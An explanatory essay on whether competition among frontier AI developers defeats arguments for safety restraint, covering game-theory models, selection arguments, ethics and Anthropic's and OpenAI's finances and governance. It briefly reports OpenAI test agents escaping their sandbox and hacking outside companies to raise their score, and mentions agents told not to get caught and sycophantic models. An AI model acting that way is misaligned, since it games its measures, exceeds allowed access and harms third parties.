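# Whether moral and safety arguments for AI alignment can survive competitive capital pressure

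## The dispute and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of their leaders say that developing AI too fast could end in catastrophe. The companies also compete for customers, investors' money and the technical lead, and one that slows down risks losing ground on all three. Some observers expect this competition to override any argument for restraint. Others think that agreements or laws can still slow the companies down together.

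In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Within nine hours, the heads of SpaceX and OpenAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry would spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, treated the two companies' conduct as a reason to distrust calls for regulation. He dared them to slow down without waiting for a government, and said that if they did not, the appeal was a bid to capture the regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the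 Frontier?*, remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, but saw the companies' conduct as a reason to regulate.

### Alignment and the time it takes

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and society intend, and not others. It failed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents broke out of the locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to try to get a higher score. The agents pursued the score itself, which OpenAI had intended as a measure of their skill. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries about a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults.

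No developer has a method that reliably prevents this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Axios quoted both in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both work for companies that benefit from moving fast, so their admissions are hard to dismiss as criticism from a rival.

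*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) gives the basic argument for why more time would help with safety. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Developers build AI in stages, and at each stage they need enough time to make sure that the next stage's systems will be safe. If the next stage comes first, they go ahead without knowing whether its systems are safe. AI can speed up safety research by doing much of it, but the amount of time still matters. AI also speeds up the building of its own successors, which is one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down now.

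Estimates of the time needed differ widely. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Both views are judgements about research that nobody has done yet. The difference still matters, because a developer with a comfortable lead might be able to slow down for a year on its own but is unlikely to manage a decade.

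### What counts as restraint

Restraint means giving up speed, revenue or a release in order to lower risk. A company that publishes safety research while releasing models as fast as it can may be doing something useful, but it is not showing restraint in this sense.

Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows down while its rivals remain free to continue. Carlsmith describes two ways to do this. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its margin for safety while keeping its place, until the margin runs out. A developer can also drop out of the race, slowing down even though it will fall behind, but the remaining racers go on creating the risk.

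Restraint also comes in degrees. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for pacing and rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a milder kind of pause, in which a company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if its rivals do not follow.

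A company that races now in order to be careful later is harder to classify. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep this option open in case a general pause cannot be obtained. Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously would widen their lead, then use it to work on safety just before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts in practice to the same thing as an openly nationalist race to win. He has a point as far as the definition goes, because such a company shows no restraint until it begins to use its lead for safety, and until then an outsider cannot tell it from a company that never will.

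### Why two developers both choose speed

If a company releases an unsafe model that causes an accident, the company bears part of the damage, and the rest falls on people who had no say in the release. Economists call the second part an externality, meaning harm that falls on others and that the actor therefore doesn't count when deciding what to do. Smoke from a factory is the textbook example.

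The following invented numbers illustrate the effect on two competing developers. Developers A and B share a market worth 8. If both are careful, or both are fast, each gets 4. If only one is fast, it gets 7 and the careful one gets 1. Going fast also creates a risk of an accident. After accounting for how likely an accident is, each fast developer causes an average loss of 2 to itself, 2 to its rival, and 10 to the public. The table shows what each developer has left after these losses. It omits the public's losses because neither developer bears them.

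| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −1, B: 5 |
| **A is fast** | A: 5, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by going fast and 4 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going fast and −1 by being careful. In both cases, going fast brings A 3 more of the market but adds 2 in risk, so A is better off by 1. B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 0, and the public loses 20. If both had been careful, each would have got 4.

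The result is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Mutual care is not an equilibrium here, since either developer could gain 1 by abandoning it. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. When rivals repeatedly cut safety for fear of losing to one that cuts more, it is usually called a race to the bottom.

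Both developers can know every number in this example, including the public's 20, and still go fast. A warning that only informs them of the danger therefore won't change their choice. To do that, it has to change what they count as their own loss. A developer would choose care if it came to treat the public's loss as its own, or to believe that its own share of the damage was more than 3.

A penalty can make care the better choice without changing what developers value. Suppose a law fines each fast developer 2. Against a careful rival, going fast now yields 3, while care yields 4. Against a fast rival, going fast yields −2, while care yields −1. Mutual care becomes the equilibrium, so nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would work, because it only has to exceed the developer's private gain from speed, which may be far less than the 12 of harm that its speed does to others.

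Such a law can fail for two reasons. First, competitive pressure may be stronger, meaning that each extra unit of effort or speed raises a developer's chance of winning by more. If a fast developer took the whole market of 8 from a careful one, the fine would have to exceed 2. Second, the law may cover only A. Then A is careful, B is fast, and A ends with −1, which is worse than with no law. A would have good reason to oppose that law even if it wanted one that covered both.

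How well the example fits AI is disputed. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies themselves seem to see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma (Martin). Carlsmith doubts that the dilemma is always so severe. If a catastrophe would ruin the winner too, a developer may prefer to be careful as long as its rival is careful too.

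### Three claims and two views

"Competition makes safety arguments pointless" can mean at least three things:

1. Safety arguments do not change what companies do.
2. They change what one company does, but not how things turn out.
3. Rules that bind everyone are out of reach, or will not hold.

In the essay *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody treats three separate claims as a single argument: companies will always trade safety for profit; if one slows down, another will push ahead; and a worldwide ban is impossible because governments would continue development in secret and companies would find ways around it. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and each has to be judged on different evidence.

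Doubts about AI companies' conduct rest on the gap between what they say and what they do. When Anthropic called in June for the option of a pause, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, said the company was raising "an option they don't actually plan to take" (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*). OpenAI, however, did change its conduct. It paused some of its training after its agents' break-out and lost time as a result. But the pause followed an accident that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had felt "viscerally", so it is weak evidence of what an argument can do alone.

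The claim about outcomes concerns what happens to everyone else. In the table, one careful developer removes half of the public's risk. Those who think unilateral restraint is useless expect a smaller reduction, because customers and capital would move to the fast rival and let it do what two companies did before. Amodei expects a larger one, through a race to the top in which rivals copy one another's safety practices because staff, customers or the public reward them. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had persuaded them, and he writes that those companies almost always took an interest in it. This is an interested party's recollection, and it concerns practices that companies can copy with little sacrifice, unlike giving up a year's lead.

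Binding rules can fail in two ways. Governments may refuse to make them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Governments may also make rules but fail to enforce them. Enforcement depends on verification, the ability to check from outside that a developer or state is keeping to a limit. The writer A. Nobody thinks that anyone with enough computing power could build dangerous AI in a basement. Carlsmith answers that frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives regulators something they can control. He concedes, though, that better algorithms are much harder to police and make any chips that escape control more potent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise that the outcome is fixed, arguing that regulation shapes what markets reward.

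The futility view is that competition for capital and markets will defeat restraint, whatever arguments people make for restraint. Holding this view consistently requires accepting the claim about rules and at least one of the other two claims. The coordination view is that agreements or binding rules can still make restraint hold and change outcomes. It requires only that the claim about rules be false. Someone who believes that no chief executive has ever given up profit for safety can still hold the coordination view, because the people to persuade would then be legislators and voters.

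The two camps disagree less about unilateral restraint than their tone suggests. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing it. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A. Nobody would agree with the statement about competitive pressure but expect its request to the US government to fail.

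Some dissenters want companies to stop even if nobody follows. Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in order to argue against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that employees who quit publicly do raise the alarm, and that this can make a general agreement more likely. On that account, one company's restraint matters mainly for how it affects the chances of such an agreement.

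Most of the dispute is therefore about rules, and people who believe in coordination disagree about whom a rule must cover. A common rule is a limit that applies to every developer at once, but "every" might mean every American company or every company on earth. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and he also wants talks with China. Lifland thinks that lead is far too short and that an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause first, to buy time and show China that it is serious. If China still refused a deal, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

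## The argument that competition weeds out restraint

A developer in a prisoner's dilemma can stay careful despite the incentive not to, accept the loss and hope that others follow. But on the futility view, a developer that accepts losses shrinks while its rivals grow, so after some years the fast companies make up nearly the whole industry. This selection argument holds even if most people in the industry mean well.

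### Four versions of the argument

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) uses the name of an ancient god, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for systems that everyone hates and everyone keeps going. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts from the essay, groups his examples under headings such as prisoner's dilemmas and races to the bottom. In one example, rats on an island have time for art while food is plentiful. When their population outgrows the food supply, the rats that give up art to forage raise more young. After enough generations no artists remain, though no rat decided to abolish art. Alexander thinks the same can happen to any value that somebody can trade for a competitive advantage.

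He also names four things that slow the process: spare resources, physical limits on what anyone can give up, competition that happens to serve customers, and coordination. He fears that technology will weaken them, and he hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

Alexander had been reading Nick Land, a British philosopher who describes capital as a process that feeds itself. Trade funds industry, industry enlarges trade, and each round comes faster than the last. In his account, capital amplifies any deviation, where a thermostat would correct it. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of his philosophy, traces how he came to think of capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. Land also argues that accelerating change leaves less time to deliberate, so a society may agree that it has a problem only when it is too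 late to act. He does not regret this. He sees humans as temporary hosts of the process, never its masters, and would rather it went further than have them restrain it.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes the argument in terms of evolutionary biology. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them. Agents that break the law can therefore spread even if nobody set out to build them.

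The forum essay by A. Nobody takes the argument to its most extreme conclusion, human extinction. Despite its title, the essay does not depend on capitalism. In replies to readers, A. Nobody called the title "catchy" and said that any competition, including rivalry between states, would have the same result. ChatGPT helped write the essay, and A. Nobody took some comfort from ChatGPT's failure to find serious flaws in it. This is weak support because, as Hendrycks himself warns, training on human approval can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear.

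The four writers disagree about whether to regret the defeat of human restraint and what to do about it. Land doubts that restraint should win. Alexander, Hendrycks and A. Nobody all regard its defeat as a loss, and Hendrycks finds it "deeply alarming" that some prominent technologists welcome the replacement of humans by AI. Hendrycks accepts the selection argument but still holds the coordination view, urging companies and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. Of the three who regret the outcome, only A. Nobody sees no realistic way to prevent it.

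### The premises

Applied to frontier developers, the argument that these writers share runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers differ in how cautious they are.
2. Caution costs speed.
3. Speed brings capital and market share.
4. Developers that fall behind lose their influence over how AI turns out.
5. Therefore faster developers replace the cautious ones, or the cautious ones stop being cautious.

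The conclusion contains two different processes, replacement and conversion. Hendrycks relies on a formula that separates them, the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δc̄ = Cov(g, c) / ḡ + E(g · Δc) / ḡ

Here c can stand for the share of its budget that a developer spends on safety, g for the factor by which the developer grows in a year, and Δc for the change in its safety share. A bar marks an industry average weighted by each developer's size at the start of the year. The covariance term (Cov) measures replacement and is negative when careful developers grow more slowly than the rest. The expected-value term (E) measures how much developers change their own conduct.

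Suppose an industry consists of two companies of equal size. The careful one spends 30 percent of its budget on safety and doubles in size each year, while the fast one spends 10 percent and triples. After a year the careful company makes up only 40 percent of the industry, and average safety spending has fallen from 20 percent to 18 percent, although neither company changed its policy. If the careful company also cuts its safety share to 20 percent for fear of falling behind, the average falls to 14 percent. In this example, conversion lowers the average by 4 percentage points, twice as much as replacement does.

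Under the same equation, a common rule can still raise average spending. Suppose the careful company continues to spend 30 percent, a law requires every developer to spend at least 25 percent, and growth rates stay as they were. The fast company still grows faster than the careful one, but the industry average rises to 27 percent. The selection argument alone therefore cannot show that binding rules fail.

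### How well the premises hold

Developers differ in caution, but selection works only if those differences last. Companies change their leaders, hire one another's staff and copy one another's policies, so a company that is careful this year may not be careful in three years. Differences between AI systems are more likely to last, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods from one model to the next. Hendrycks's version of the argument, in which AI systems compete and companies do the selecting, is stronger in this respect than a version about company policies.

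Caution does not always put a company at a disadvantage. Parents pay more for safe baby products, and few businesses want an AI agent that ignores its instructions. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, accepts this and narrows the claim to safety that does not also help a company win. Competing companies neglect this kind of safety almost by definition. How much safety falls into this category depends on what customers notice and care about, and they can care very little. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of buyers took them.

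Hendrycks cites the history of chess programs as evidence that performance has been winning over safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on explicit rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero taught itself chess and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Developers gave up a safety property for performance. However, no rival was offering equal performance with inspectable rules, so the episode shows a whole field changing its methods rather than careful companies losing to careless ones. Hendrycks's own example of commercial aviation suggests that safety can improve despite competition. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years under a regulator that must approve every new design.

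The amount of capital that speed attracts can vary. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any economic force above zero as if it were unlimited. She gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 what mould did to bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. People can have a strong reason to develop something and still not act on it for a decade. The example is less reassuring for AI, because investors have already noticed how much money it could make.

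Whether laggards lose their influence depends on how much slack they have, meaning spare resources that let a competitor survive without doing its utmost. Alexander's rats had time for art as long as food was plentiful. A developer with cash in the bank, loyal customers or a rich owner can likewise afford some restraint. Unlike a starving rat, a company that falls to second or third place survives, and it still employs researchers and can lobby for laws.

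Selection also takes time, especially when the gap in growth rates is small. If the fast company in the example keeps tripling each year while the careful one doubles, the careful one's share falls from 50 to 12 percent in five years. If the fast company grows only 2.1-fold a year, the careful one still has 44 percent after five years. Selection that slow may come too late to determine who builds the decisive systems. And with only a handful of frontier developers, one lucky research bet can outweigh a steady advantage in speed.

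*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to *Meditations on Moloch*, argues that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that his conclusion weakens if people are even 5 percent less selfish. This is a good answer to the prisoner's dilemma, where a little concern for others can change a player's choice. It is a weaker answer to selection, which removes competitors that act unselfishly, whatever their motives, unless they have the slack to survive.

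A. Nobody also makes a second argument, which does not depend on selection. Critics said that the essay assumed humanity could not cooperate. A. Nobody replied that it assumes only that cooperation will be incomplete, because a single hostile AI is enough. If that is right, the outcome depends on the least cautious developer, and the industry's average caution hardly matters. But a lone defector must also be able to build such a system, and may take longer than the whole industry would have. The extra time is valuable if safety researchers can use it.

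### Competitive pressure as a slope

In Dafoe's account, competitive pressure is how much a small change in a developer's effort to win changes its chance of winning, while its rival's effort stays fixed. The selection argument is strong when this pressure is high, because a developer that diverts even a little effort to safety becomes much less likely to win. The argument weakens as the pressure falls, and when the pressure is close to zero, a developer can divert some effort to safety with almost no effect on its chance of winning.

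The following figures assume the curve is logistic, an S-shape that Grace also uses in one of her models. The chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−kd)), where d is the developer's lead in units of effort and k measures how much effort matters compared with luck. The value of k is 0.1 in the last row and 1 in the others.

| Situation | Chance of winning | With one more unit of effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
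| Level with the rival | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Four units ahead | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| Five units behind | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| Level, but mostly luck | 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 points |

Competitive pressure is about twenty times stronger on a developer in a close race than on one with a large lead. It is also weak on a developer that is far behind, and in a contest decided mostly by chance. But as the leader uses up its lead on safety, it moves back towards the steep middle of the curve, where each further unit of caution reduces its chance of winning by more than the last.

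The size of the prize matters as much as the slope. If winning is worth a trillion dollars, a gain of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of winning is worth $11 billion, which even a developer with a comfortable lead may find hard to pass up. The frontier developers of 2026 seem to be nearer the steep part of the curve anyway, judging by their employees' statement on pacing.

Dafoe expects that as pressure rises, some competitors will drop out because they cannot keep up, and the rest will put more into winning and less into everything else. This can happen even when the risk falls only on the competitors. He compares the contest to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the highest bidder gets the prize. In the textbook case with two equal bidders, each bids half the prize's value on average, so together they spend its full value. When part of the risk falls on outsiders, the contest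 wastes more than the prize is worth.

### When winning may also mean losing

Grace's main reply is that building dangerous AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. She starts with a simple arms race between two players who each own 10 units. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. She then supposes that if one or both players build, there is a 50 percent chance of destroying everything they both own. The table shows what one player can expect.

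| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to do what the rival does. If the rival holds back, building loses 1 unit on average and holding back loses nothing. If the rival builds, building loses 6 and holding back loses 10. It is now an equilibrium for both to hold back, but it is also one for both to build.

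The result depends on the chance of disaster, p. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20p, which is above zero only if p is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, a player can expect −1 − 10p from building and −10 from holding back, so building is better if p is below 90 percent. With these payoffs, a player should always build if p is below 45 percent, copy the rival if it is between 45 and 90 percent, and never build if it is higher. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. She argues that nobody can call the situation an arms race without first estimating the danger.

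An argument about risk can do more here than in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that comes to believe the danger is 60 percent rather than 20 has a selfish reason to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. That expectation is fragile because developers disagree about the danger, and one that puts it at 20 percent will build. Its rival then does better by building too, even if it puts the danger at 60 percent. A single optimist can therefore restart the race, and if speed brings capital, the money will go to optimists. To hold back safely, a developer needs its rivals to share its estimate of the danger and must know that they do.

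Grace expects coordination to be easier than the futility view allows. She argues that it can come from shared information, from stigma, or from similar laws that countries pass separately, and she lists valuable technologies that people have held back without a global agreement. Writing in TIME in 2023, she compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint first and would be less careful. She added that most people would hardly care whether Meta or Microsoft came first, while researchers and investors might care very much. This point gives the futility view some support, because researchers and investors are the people who decide how fast to go.

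A. Nobody rejects one popular precedent, the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, arguing that industry had a substitute for them, while nothing can substitute for an AI that outperforms all others. This is a fair objection to a total ban on AI. It has less force against pacing, since a company that delays its next model can keep selling its current one.

### From "someone else would do it" to "so I may"

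If the selection argument is right, a faster rival would take any place that a careful developer gave up. People in the industry may then reason that they may as well build the dangerous system, since someone else would build it anyway. That is an ethical inference, and it can be mistaken even if the prediction about rivals is true.

Jonathan Glover observes in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that most people would not take this excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by the difference they make. He groups it with other arguments from insignificance, such as the plea that a contribution is too small to count. Against that plea, he imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has obviously done harm. If each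 bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the village goes just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm, even if nobody could perceive it. He calls this the Principle of Divisibility.

The principle suits harms that come in degrees. Glover treats all-or-nothing outcomes differently, since an extra vote for a candidate who loses anyway achieves nothing. An AI catastrophe either happens or does not, but its probability comes in degrees, and each developer that speeds up the race can raise it slightly.

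Dividing up the harm does not settle cases where somebody else would step in. If one bandit stays at home and a stranger takes his place, the villagers are no better off. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but if that excused them both, nobody would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit applies the same reasoning to a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to the pain of a thousand victims.

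Frontier developers resemble the two gunmen in an important way. When one developer says that a rival would build the system anyway, this may be true only because the rival reasons the same way. On Parfit's view, the industry as a whole therefore acts wrongly. His view gives less guidance to a single company that would gladly stop if the others did but cannot persuade them to.

Fairness is another reason for restraint. Glover distinguishes between a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, and a person who does not vote, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) include the objection that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. This objection applies mainly to agreements, because a developer that races takes advantage of its rivals only if they are holding back.

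Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, objected to judging such choices only by their results. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the work with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on well-being, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thought this asked George to set aside the convictions his life rests on simply because of what somebody else would do, and he called it an attack on George's integrity.

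George's situation closely resembles that of a safety-minded AI company, whose staff may say that a more reckless company would lead if theirs did not. Integrity can give an engineer a reason to refuse the work even if refusing changes nothing. It is less useful as a guide to policy, because the people at risk from AI care more about whether the danger falls than about who refused to contribute to it.

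The excuse also assumes that rivals would replace all of the lost work, which is rarely certain. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) records a related worry about Glover's discussion, that people would use specious claims of making no difference to justify terrible behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and rivals would make up nearly all the work lost if one developer withdrew. If the withdrawal still lowered the probability of the catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, it would prevent 800,000 deaths on average. Parfit considered it a mistake to ignore very small chances when very many lives depend on them.

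Small effects can also favour staying. If the same developer's safety research lowers the probability by 0.02 points and would end if the developer withdrew, leaving would do more harm than good. Both figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But a developer that says its presence makes the race safer is claiming that its research lowers the probability by more than its participation raises it, and it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

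## What pulls on a company's decisions: investors, staff, customers and liability

Competition for capital affects a developer through decisions that particular people make. Investors decide what its shares are worth, staff decide whether to stay, customers decide whose model to buy, and courts decide who pays for accidents. Any of them can push the developer to move faster or to take more care, and one person can have reasons to want both. For example, an engineer who worries about safety may also own shares that lose value when a release is delayed.

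### From computing bills to release dates

A developer must commit money to computing power before it knows what the resulting model will earn, and buying late costs more. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity also contributed to the loss.

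Anthropic has therefore signed contracts that run far into the future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so the $895.4 billion equals about thirteen years of revenue. Most of it is not due soon, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within twelve months at $70 billion. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current rate, before staff pay, so the company needs either fast growth or more money from investors.

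OpenAI is privately owned and does not publish quarterly accounts. In November 2025, Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. The revenue figure is now out of date, so the two companies' ratios are not comparable. But OpenAI, too, ordered computing power before it had the sales to pay for it.

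Sales depend on having better models than rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to Claude models that users disliked and to an impressive competitor from OpenAI. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Mills notes can be cheaper to run. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, Anthropic's investors are funding the kind of acceleration that worries its chief executive.

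In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. The sale raised more than $81.3 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Nearly all the money went to the company, because earlier shareholders sold only 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer, as Anthropic (2026) announced.

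These figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost. Suppose Anthropic's next model would raise quarterly revenue by another 47 percent, from $17 billion to $25 billion, and the company holds it back for three months to finish safety work. If sales stay flat during the delay, Anthropic gives up $8 billion in revenue and still owes its suppliers about $17.5 billion for the quarter. Suppose also that investors respond by valuing the company at $1.2 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion. To raise another $80 billion, it would have to sell 6.7 percent of itself instead of 5.3 percent, which makes new capital only modestly more expensive. The existing shareholders, who include many of the staff, lose far more, because their holdings are worth $300 billion less.

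Anthropic could survive such a delay. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it had to pay over the following year, and the share sale has added to that. Mowshowitz points out that the company had spent very little of what it had raised. So Anthropic does not have to race to stay solvent, at least in late 2026, though that may change as more of its commitments fall due. For now, the financial pressure comes mostly from what Anthropic's owners stand to lose, and the strength of that pressure depends on how much power they have over the board.

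### What protects a board from its investors

Shareholders can ordinarily replace a company's directors or sue them, but Anthropic limits both powers. It is a public benefit corporation, which pursues profit alongside a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against this purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that this duty protects directors from lawsuits by investors angry about a safety decision. A board that held back a profitable model could defend its choice in court.

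Public benefit corporation status permits restraint but does little to compel it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so people who might suffer from an AI accident cannot use it to make a board more careful. Investors can also protect themselves in advance by paying less for the shares, a possibility that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised in June. Anthropic later priced its shares above its proposed range, so any discount was too small to spoil the sale, though nobody knows what an ordinary company with the same business would have fetched.

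Anthropic's public shareholders have little voting power. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. People familiar with the plan said the share would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders' share elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four.

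The trust could lose its board majority through one of its four seats. If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. An ally in that seat would give the founders' three directors a majority of four. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees, who include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, are suited to good corporate governance but not especially to AI safety. Shortly before the filing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public, and presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

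These arrangements make it hard for outside investors to force Anthropic's board to release a model, but they do not stop suppliers from demanding payment, customers from leaving or engineers from resigning. In 2023, OpenAI's board had strong legal protection from investors and still failed in its attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a company to raise money. In 2023 the charity's board still controlled the company, and investors had no vote on the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

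Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, so the employees had somewhere to go. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Altman returned after five days, and only one of those four directors stayed on the board.

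The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. But OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff, so the board would have controlled very little if they had left. This supports the futility view, since investors who had no vote got the result they wanted once the employees wanted it too.

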